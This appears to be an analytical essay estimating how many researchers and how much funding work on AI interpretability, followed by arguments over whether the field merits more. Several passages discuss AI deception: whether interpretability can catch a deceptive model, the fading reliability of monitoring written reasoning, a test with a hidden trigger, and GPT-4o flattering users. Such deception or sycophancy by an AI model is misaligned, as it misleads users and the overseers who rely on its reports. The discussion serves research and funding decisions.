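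The list also leaves out most academics. It includes Bau's group but not Yonatan Belinkov or Christopher Potts, who both regularly publish on interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark alone has 23 authors, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering*, a web page that lists recent work of this kind. Most of them presumably work on interpretability only part of the time, but even a fifth of each person's time would add up to four to five FTEs.

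Some mistakes in the list affect only the total. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Three entries, totaling 25 FTEs, are for groups that had closed by 2025. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put the real number at about 18.

The table shows how much each choice matters. The adjustments for Anthropic, DeepMind and academia are guesses, because none of them publishes a suitable count.

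| Change to the list | Interpretability FTEs | All FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 645 | 18.9% |
| Leave out the closed groups | 122 | 620 | 19.7% |
| Count Apart Research once, with 40 FTEs | 122 | 635 | 19.2% |
| Count only half of Anthropic's people as interpretability | 102 | 645 | 15.8% |
| Count 10 of DeepMind's people as interpretability | 132 | 645 | 20.5% |
| Add 100 FTEs of academic interpretability | 222 | 745 | 29.8% |

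The list's biggest problem is the academics it leaves out; the clerical errors hardly matter. These academics are also the hardest people to count, because a professor who publishes on interpretability may not think of the work as AI safety. When a reader raised this criticism, McAleese accepted it and agreed that the list measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. The list is useful for that purpose, but 122 is probably too low as an estimate of how many people do interpretability research.

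### A headcount by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by research agenda instead of by organisation and gives a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most agendas. This lets it include academics and people at companies whose main business is something else. The reviewers say that they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry, so the ranges are rough.

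They give 100 to 200 FTEs to reverse engineering alone. McAleese's figure for the whole of interpretability falls inside this range. Arb Research's figures for all the agendas it puts under interpretability are:

| Agenda | What researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Find a model's circuits and describe what they compute | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations into features, mostly with SAEs | 50–100 |
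| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts such as deception, and watch them | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Change activations to steer a model | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to particular training examples | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools on present safety problems | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | Work that fits nowhere else | 30–60 |
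| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model says something it believes is false | 10–50 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Representation geometry | Study the shapes that activations form | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 |
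| Causal abstractions | Test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | Compare how networks and people learn | 4 |

Adding up the last column would count many people more than once. Nanda's name appears under five of these agendas, and Jack Lindsey's under three. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have the same range and the same ten names. Those names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the ten can't all be full-time interpretability researchers.

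The same groups also turn up in the lists of papers, so leaving out the agendas that share a name doesn't solve the problem. Simplex's researchers, for example, are named under representation geometry, but one of their papers is listed under reverse engineering. It is safest to estimate only a minimum for the whole field, which is 100 FTEs in 2025 if the estimate for reverse engineering is about right. The field probably had many more, since some people who work on SAEs or steering do little reverse engineering.

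The FTE ranges don't match the number of publications either. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts for sparse coding (50 to 100 FTEs) but only three for pragmatic interpretability (30 to 60 FTEs). Pragmatic researchers are unlikely to be that much less productive. Google DeepMind only named the approach in a post in December 2025, so the reviewers probably listed most of the earlier work under other approaches.

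Interpretability's share depends on what else counts as safety work. Arb Research's review estimates that more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", work on making models behave better through ordinary training, mostly on the teams that prepare chatbots for release. McAleese's list doesn't include those teams. Adding 500 people to his total would cut interpretability's share from 19 to 11 per cent.

Both counts are about a year old, and neither includes AI agents. Agents ran most of the experiments described in the final write-ups of ARC's 2026 contest, so the number of people is becoming a weaker guide to how much research gets done.

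### Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* examined Open Philanthropy's grant database in October 2024 and found $28 million in grants for technical safety so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68 per cent. The other 32 per cent, about $9 million, was divided among interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, training new researchers and several smaller categories, so interpretability received well under $9 million. An equal split among six categories would have given it about $1.5 million.

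The year was also unusual because many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Excluding evaluation grants, the analysis projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, down from $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. A large grant often covers several years but counts in the year the funder makes it, so some of this drop may come from timing.

The analysis classified most grants by their names, which probably understates funding for interpretability. A grant called "general support" can pay for any kind of research, including interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* mentions that graduates of the training programmes it funds have contributed to interpretability and other areas. One of these programmes, MATS, trains more than 100 people a year. A database would list a grant to MATS as training, even if many of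 its participants worked on SAEs.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas, several of which involved interpretability. It planned to spend roughly $40 million across all 21 areas over five months, and said it might spend more if the proposals were good enough. People sometimes mistakenly quote the $40 million as interpretability funding.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund compiles from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million. That is almost fifteen times the $28 million for 2024, but most of the difference probably comes from what each figure covers. The 2024 figure is for technical research over part of the year, while the 2025 figure adds up two whole funds, which also pay for things like policy work.

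Even the totals for one funder in one year differ between sources. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. Manifund points out that this is more than the $324 million listed for its entire AI fund in the public database, so the database must be missing some grants. Entries also change after publication. The 2025 total for the other fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

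None of these figures separates out interpretability. The bulletin mentions only a few sources of money that name it specifically:

- Schmidt Sciences, which gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, ran a call for interpretability proposals that closed on 26 May 2026. It had planned to decide by the summer but had announced no winners by 1 November. It is also running a competition between teams of interpretability researchers with Bau's group.
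- The Astera Institute mainly supports Simplex.
- Mercor, a company that sells training data, has promised $5 million for safety research and lists interpretability as one of several topics.

Another approach is to estimate what the work costs. McAleese's interpretability groups, excluding Anthropic and Goodfire, had 53 FTEs in 2025. If each cost between $150,000 (a reasonable guess for a doctoral student with some computing) and $400,000 (for an experienced researcher at a well-funded non-profit), the total would be between $8 million and $21 million a year. This isn't an estimate of charitable giving, because some of these groups are companies with investors and many academics are missing. Still, interpretability work outside the big companies probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year at most, which is small compared with the totals for all of AI safety.

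### Government programmes

The US programme AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it together, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each, and the deadline for abstracts was 6 November 2026. If the round made ten awards and the money were divided equally among the four topics, interpretability would get just under $4 million. The real amount could be very different, because one university team may well work on several of the topics.

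The main British programme is the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute. It covers alignment in general, and only part of its money is public. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities among its backers, but nobody has published how much each one gave. The institute also employs researchers who work on models' internals, paid from its ordinary budget. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This is a company donation rather than government funding, and interpretability is at most part of it.

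An older American programme also combined government and charitable money. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, partly on methods for inspecting what models have learned, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Adding up government and charitable spending for those years could therefore count the $5 million twice.

Government funding that doesn't mention AI safety is harder to find. A university may use its ordinary research budget to pay a professor who studies language models, and that professor's doctoral students may have general scholarships. In many countries, these sources probably fund most academic interpretability research, but no database labels them as interpretability funding.

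### Venture capital and the price of Goodfire

Venture capital is the easiest funding to track because start-ups often announce it. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round in 2024. In 2025, less than a year after it was founded, it raised another $50 million, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led that round, and Anthropic took part. A third round in 2026 raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The three rounds total $207 million.

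This is far more than any charity is known to have given to a single interpretability group, but it isn't annual spending. Goodfire had about 29 people in 2025. At $1 million per person, including computing, they would cost $29 million a year, and the third round alone would pay for about five years. The company will surely hire more people and spend the money faster. It also has a product to build and sell, so some of the money will go to engineers and sales staff.

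The largest number connected with the field is a possible acquisition price, which is even less like research funding. On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. A second article from The Information says the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership.

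If the sale had gone ahead, the $5 billion would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. Research funding would have grown only to the extent that OpenAI then spent more on the team than Goodfire would have. The price was about four times what investors had paid earlier in the year, which suggests that at least one big company thought interpretability could help with an urgent problem. But one possible buyer's interest is weak evidence of what the research is worth, especially when that buyer has just had a series of security failures.

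On the same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Transluce, both on McAleese's list, among four outside groups that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If OpenAI pays for this work, the same money will be both laboratory spending and income for an interpretability company.

### What the laboratories might spend

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI probably spend more on interpretability than charities do, but they don't publish the figures. Outsiders can at best estimate this spending by multiplying the number of researchers by the cost per researcher. The estimate below is for 2025.

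| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at Anthropic | 20 | 40 | Half or all of the people on McAleese's list |
| Researchers at Google DeepMind | 8 | 15 | The eight authors of the team's December 2025 post, or half of the 30 people on the list |
| Researchers at OpenAI | 3 | 10 | A guess, out of the 15 people on the list |
| Pay per researcher, including shares | $300,000 | $900,000 | Estimates of median salaries at the three companies in 2023 for the low figure, a guess for the high one |
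| Total spending for each dollar of pay | $1.60 | $3.30 | The accounts of two AI safety non-profits, MIRI and Redwood Research |

The low case is

31 researchers × $300,000 × 1.6 ≈ $15 million,

and the high case is

65 researchers × $900,000 × 3.3 ≈ $193 million.

The high case is about 13 times the low one. Pay accounts for a factor of three, and the number of researchers and the other costs each account for a factor of about two. Pay is especially hard to estimate because much of it comes as shares. Shares worth $200,000 when granted may be worth several times that a year later, and it isn't obvious which value should count as spending on research.

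Computing is the weakest part of the estimate. Non-profits' accounts are a poor guide because a researcher at a laboratory can use far more computing than one at a non-profit. If renting an AI chip costs $2 an hour, running one for a year costs about $17,500. The low case leaves $180,000 per researcher for everything except pay, enough for about ten chips and nothing else. The high case leaves about $2.1 million, enough for nearly 120 chips. Training an SAE with millions of features on a frontier model takes a lot of computing, so the true figure for Anthropic is unlikely to be near the bottom of the range. Even the top of the range could be too low if a laboratory gave its interpretability team thousands of chips for months at a time.

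A similar calculation for 2023 gave about $32 million a year for all safety research, of which interpretability was only a part, at the same three companies and a smaller one, Conjecture. Salaries and teams have grown since then, so a figure in the middle of the new range is plausible, perhaps $40 million to $100 million. This is a judgement, and anyone with access to one laboratory's budget could easily improve on it.

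The estimate also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies, some of which employ people who publish on interpretability. And it counts only researchers, so it omits the cost of engineers who build the tools for reading activations from a production model and may be on another team.

### Totals that nobody can trace

Articles and funding appeals often give one figure for the world's yearly spending on interpretability. Many of these figures come from a chain of citations that ends in an article with no list of grants or salaries, so a figure repeated in ten places may be a single guess.

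Two people could honestly report very different totals for annual spending on interpretability from the figures above. One who counted only Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024 would get less than $9 million, while one who treated Goodfire's third round as spending for 2026 and added the top of the range for the laboratories would get more than $340 million. A reader who saw one total after the other might conclude that the field had grown enormously.

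Adding the four kinds of money together also counts some of it twice. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is spending for Anthropic and funding for Goodfire. Charities also give money to other charities, which then give it to researchers, and Manifund warns that some of the money in its table appears in more than one row for this reason. Tallies that sort grants by topic can also include unrelated grants. One online tally of interpretability grants includes donations to malaria charities, a mistake that is visible in the list of grants but not in the total.

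## The argument over whether interpretability deserves more or less

People who disagree about how many resources interpretability should get argue mostly about whether the research works and whether it will work in time. They seldom start from the resources it has now, which nobody knows precisely. A funder also needs to know what one more researcher would add and what that person would otherwise do.

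### The case for more

The best-known appeal for more interpretability research is Amodei's 2025 essay, which warns that very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, but reliable interpretability might not arrive until 2030 to 2035. He considers it unacceptable to rely on such systems without knowing how they work. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the research, and academics, especially neuroscientists, to join it. He also says Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions, so rivals who dislike that should invest too.

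He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, and to restrict exports of AI chips to China, but he doesn't ask them for research money. He thinks effective export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

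The gap between Amodei's two sets of dates is three to nine years, so faster research would have to close most of it. He doesn't estimate how much time extra researchers would save. His best answer is that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find problems. This is a good reason to fund methods that already help a little, but a weaker reason to fund a programme that is useful only once complete.

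A policy memo from June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, does ask for public money. It recommends that the US government:

- make interpretability a priority in its national research plan and support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results;
- sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, to look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes use and try to repair them;
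- prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI.

The memo's figure of 5 to 10 years comes from Amodei, and it also cites a forecast of human-level AI by 2027. It concedes that the research may not succeed and argues that the potential reward justifies the cost. The same argument would justify many other long shots, so it can't show that interpretability is a better one.

A more practical problem with the preference in government purchasing is that officials would need to rank AI systems by how interpretable they are. The memo says this is currently difficult and suggests developing benchmarks, citing the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. But that benchmark compares methods on the same few models, so officials couldn't use it to judge which of two companies' products is easier to understand.

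In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau and his co-authors made more specific requests: steady funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility for studying models' internals; computing reserved for interpretability; and a government working group on standards. These requests are based on the assumption that a lack of access to large models holds academics back more than a lack of ideas does.

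The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, names interpretability as a research priority. It calls for a research programme led by DARPA, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, by the law firm Akin Gump, also mentions a focus on interpretability in the next national research plan, much as the memo had proposed.

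The plan's reason, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, is that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. This argument applies to today's systems, so it doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. It holds only if research can make models predictable enough to trust in such settings.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for universities applying to the resulting programme, also argues that private industry underfunds problems specific to national security because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's web page, also titled *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses to an earlier request for information. The responses are good evidence that universities would take the money, but little evidence of what they would achieve with it.

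### Segerie's objection: other methods would do it better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, reviewed Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability research might reduce the risks from AI and rejected most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). His general objection is that people could probably achieve the same goals better without interpretability.

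He applies this above all to deception, which he considers the main motive for the research. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deceptive models. Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He also quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a factory robot needn't have a plan for what to do in a jungle. Segerie expected that if a company did discover deception in a model, ordinary prompting would have played a large part.

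He adds that the research can do harm by giving people a false sense of control, helping companies look responsible while they build more dangerous systems, and leading to more capable models. He would rather see more people work on governance, adversarial testing and training methods that keep a model's reasoning readable, though he still thinks some researchers should do interpretability.

Richard Ngo replied in the comments on Segerie's post that nobody can foresee what big breakthroughs will make possible, and he later made much the same point against Google DeepMind's approach. This is a fair objection to demanding that each project explain in detail how it would make the world safer. But it applies to basic research in general, so it doesn't help a funder choose between kinds of basic research.

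Events since 2023 have weakened Segerie's alternative more than Ngo's reply did. Segerie estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to do much of their reasoning in text that people can monitor. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had changed its priorities partly because written reasoning was becoming less reliable. If that continues, monitoring such reasoning, one of the main methods Segerie preferred, will work less well. His broader objection has held up better, since black-box tools were still the most successful on AuditBench.

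### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection: models are too complex

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A current model takes up terabytes, and it probably wouldn't have needed to be so big if its behaviour could be explained in a paragraph. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

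Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it won't work, though they don't want all of it to stop.

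They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that represent a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. But the argument about compression applies here too. A single direction for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit, so it should leave out even more of the unusual cases. The argument is a good reason to doubt that any short explanation can guarantee safety, whether it describes a circuit or a direction.

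The record is better evidence for their preference. In AxBench, difference in means, a method of the kind they favour, outperformed SAEs. The complaint about months of work is somewhat weaker now that AI agents run many such experiments. But the agents can't fix an explanation that fails when the format changes.

### The 2023 dialogue: a reasonable bet with a very high bar

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* records a written discussion from 2023 between Nanda and two sceptics from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. Greenblatt was sceptical of reverse-engineering but called it a reasonable bet for some resources. He would accept an "industrial policy" that subsidised it before it could compete with other methods, provided researchers eventually compared them.

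Greenblatt's main worry was how much an explanation would have to cover. By a rough calculation, an explanation that captured less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's improvement over a crude word-frequency model at predicting text would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessor could then lie in the unexplained part. He suggested a target of 99 per cent.

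Nanda found this compelling but thought the important differences between the two models might be concentrated in a few places. If so, researchers could explain those places and ignore most of the rest. The sceptics doubted that anyone could understand the important parts that well without understanding what they depend on. The participants didn't settle this, and Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic if he came to believe that 99 per cent was necessary.

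Sceptics also doubted that a clean result from even a much better version of the research would cut the odds of deception more than tenfold. A tenfold cut would still be very useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. It is about what a clean result from an auditor who catches 90 per cent of flawed models would provide.

### Potts's answer, and two of his examples

Christopher Potts replied to views like these in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. He argues that networks are not too complex to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists study much less convenient systems without giving up. This shows that experiments on networks are easy to run, but a network can still be hard to explain, as ARC found with one that had 432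 parameters.

He also disputes the claim that the research has brought no practical gains. His examples include an image classifier that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus improved in 2013, language models inspired by induction heads, better steering methods, and improved vision transformers. The first two are worth checking to see whether looking inside a network caused the gain and whether the gain would have happened anyway.

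Zeiler and Fergus used interpretability to improve a leading image classifier. They made pictures of what its early layers responded to and saw gaps and distortions. They then used smaller filters and moved them across the image in smaller steps, which lowered the error. The link from analysis to improvement is unusually direct. But other researchers could have found the same change by trying several filter sizes, and much deeper networks overtook theirs within about a year, so the analysis probably brought progress forward only a little.

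Induction heads are a harder case. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, so a model that has read "Mary Jones" can complete a later "Mary" with "Jones". The designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer meant to handle long texts with less computation, tested for this ability while developing their model. Interpretability research had suggested the test, but the test measures behaviour, and someone could have devised it without knowing about any attention head.

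Segerie counts the same example as a harm because it helped make AI more capable. But he also argues that researchers discovered the sudden gain in this ability by measuring behaviour, and that interpretability only showed that the gain coincided with the appearance of the heads. If so, interpretability deserves less blame as well as less credit.

In a comment on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that he didn't think anyone had used interpretability to make a major contribution to AI capabilities that wouldn't have happened without it. He wouldn't trust a paper introducing a technique as the main evidence that the technique is good. Another commenter answered that Chris Olah's work had shaped the way many people think about deep learning. That may be true, but it is very hard to measure, and Gao thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere.

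Potts makes his case easier by defining interpretability broadly. He counts informal analysis of how networks behave if it leads to better architectures. But when OpenAI used informal analysis to find out why GPT-4o had begun to flatter its users excessively, he doesn't count that as a success for interpretability, because nobody found a circuit or blamed particular activations. He would have to drop some of his practical gains if he applied this stricter definition throughout. Under his broader definition, the GPT-4o analysis would be the safety success that he says is missing.

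That admission is also a little out of date. Anthropic has since used model internals to help audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Both cases are the kind of example Potts was looking for, though neither proves that the field has justified its funding.

Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs running behavioural attacks on the model. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. This supports a long-term interpretability programme alongside other work, and it is compatible with thinking that the field already has enough people.

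### A valuable field can have too many people

Most of these arguments are about whether interpretability is valuable on average. A funder deciding on one more grant needs to know the marginal value, meaning what one more researcher would add, which can be very different from the average.

Suppose 150 people work on interpretability and 50 on another safety problem. The first 100 interpretability researchers each produce 10 units of value. The good projects then run out, and each additional researcher adds only 2. In the other field, each of the first 100 people adds 5.

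| | Researchers | Total value | Average value | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 150 | 1,100 | 7.3 | 2 |
| Other field | 50 | 250 | 5 | 5 |

Interpretability produces more value than the other field, both in total and per person, so closing it down would be a serious loss. But it is still overfunded, because moving 50 people to the other field would raise the combined output from 1,350 units to 1,500, with 1,000 from interpretability and 500 from the other field. Moving a 51st person would lower the total.

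Returns don't always diminish. Suppose a complete method for understanding networks would be worth a further 5,000 units, and each extra researcher raised the chance of finding it by 0.1 percentage points. Each would then add 5 units on average to the 2 they already produce, and interpretability would again be the better choice. The case for ambitious research rests on a similar calculation, but nobody knows how much a complete method would be worth or how much each researcher raises the chance of finding one.

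Segerie offers some evidence that too many newcomers choose interpretability. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were about it, and interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as others. He was less confident that interpretability was overrepresented among senior researchers. These figures are more than three years old, and an additional researcher can still be valuable in a popular field, but the figures make it plausible that some beginners would contribute more elsewhere.

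Gao has a more charitable explanation for interpretability's popularity. He says it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, while many other kinds of alignment research are miserable to work on. He often argues that more people should take on those problems anyway. But a problem with no clear projects may be neglected because an extra person can't do much about it, so a neglected problem won't necessarily benefit much from more people.

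### Mechanistic work and other uses of a model's internals

Hendrycks and Hiscott want, roughly, less reverse-engineering but more research on what happens inside models. The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue were also hopeful about methods that use a model's internals without explaining them piece by piece. When one participant suggested watching for neurons connected with murder and deception, a sceptic answered that a probe would work better. One sceptic thought Segerie went too far in extending his pessimism from reverse-engineering to less ambitious ways of understanding internals.

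The recent successes with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 relied mostly on simple steering vectors and natural language autoencoders, so they strengthen the argument for studying a network's internals more than the argument for breaking the network into parts.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that natural language autoencoders may not advance understanding either, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description. It urges researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving results. A funder who agreed could budget for the two goals separately and judge the work on each by its own standard.

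Government programmes use the word "interpretability" even more broadly. Of the five interpretability challenges in the AI Forge guide, one is to find ways to trace the causes of long-running failures "without access to model internals". Another is about how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research. These may be excellent topics, but someone who reads that the US government is putting more money into interpretability could easily overestimate how much of it will go to work on activations or circuits.

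### Safety money and commercial money

The post Gao commented on compares interpretability to the American space programme, which arguably got more money because its rockets were also useful for missiles. On this view, companies favour interpretability over other safety research because it may help them build better AI.

Greenblatt was sympathetic to the claim that much of what AI companies call safety work has commercial motives and does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But he doubted that mechanistic interpretability gets much more money because it is a good commercial investment in itself. He guessed that less than half of the funding for company staff who say they work on takeover risk depends on a direct commercial case. He based this on personal experience and didn't set out his reasons.

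Another commenter suggested that the motive was instead to train people to become ordinary machine-learning engineers. Greenblatt doubted that Google DeepMind did interpretability work for this reason, but thought it might motivate some junior hiring at Anthropic. He found it plausible that many people enter the field to gain skills and later move to well-paid jobs, but noted that this is a different claim with very different implications.

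The reasons companies and beginners choose interpretability matter mainly to donors. If companies fund it to make money, they may continue after a donor withdraws. If beginners choose it to advance their careers, a donor who pays for their training may be subsidising the companies' future engineers. Some of that training would still benefit safety if the skills are useful for other safety research.

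Amodei and DARPA appear to disagree about whether interpretability has a commercial case. Amodei expects it to give Anthropic a business advantage, for example in mortgage decisions, which lenders may have to explain by law. DARPA wants public funding for interpretability because the payoff isn't immediate. Both could be right, because a tool that explains why a bank refused a loan may not be able to find a model's hidden goal. DARPA also hopes its projects will reduce the uncertainty enough for AI companies to invest, which should make public funding unnecessary.

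Commercial interest has grown since Greenblatt's comment, as Goodfire's rising valuation shows. This gives charities a reason to look for projects that companies won't pay for, such as independent checks of the companies' own claims, but not to assume that safety research has enough money.

### What would change people's minds

The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue proposed unusually specific tests. One was to explain why a chat model refuses requests, well enough to write completely innocent-looking requests that it will refuse. Another was to train a model to do something odd under a rare condition, such as adopting a sad tone when a text contains incorrect code, and see whether researchers could find the condition from the model's internals. For each test, they wanted a serious comparison with other methods. In 2024, researchers found a direction that controls refusal, which was a step towards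 the first test, but controlling refusals is easier than predicting surprising ones.

Segerie's argument suggests that he should value interpretability more if it repeatedly found serious deception that prompting and written reasoning had missed, though he doesn't set this test himself. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the attention the field gets should depend on its track record. For them, the most relevant result would be a detailed circuit that predicted unusual cases better than a single direction did, on a task that neither side had chosen to suit its own method.

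Supporters should also accept evidence against their case. If auditors of many realistic models found no more problems with access to the models' internals than without it, Amodei's case for urgency would be much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for government purchasing would fail if systems ranked as more interpretable were no more reliable in use. DARPA could check whether companies continue its projects with their own money after the grants end. It should also measure whether explanations help operators notice a model's errors, because its guide warns that automated explanations can be fluent but false and lead people to trust a system too much.

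Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field mainly lacks better criteria for judging its work, not new methods. They would judge research by whether it leads to concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability. If they are right, a larger budget would achieve more if funders allocated it by these criteria than by the old ones. Ngo would object that such a rule would reject the most important discoveries, so a funder might apply it to most grants and exempt a fixed share.

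None of these tests measures marginal value directly. Funders could estimate it better by asking reviewers to compare the best rejected interpretability proposals with the weakest accepted proposals in other areas, without telling them which had been accepted. If the rejected proposals looked better, interpretability would probably deserve more money. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals covered 21 research areas, so it would have been a good opportunity to try this.
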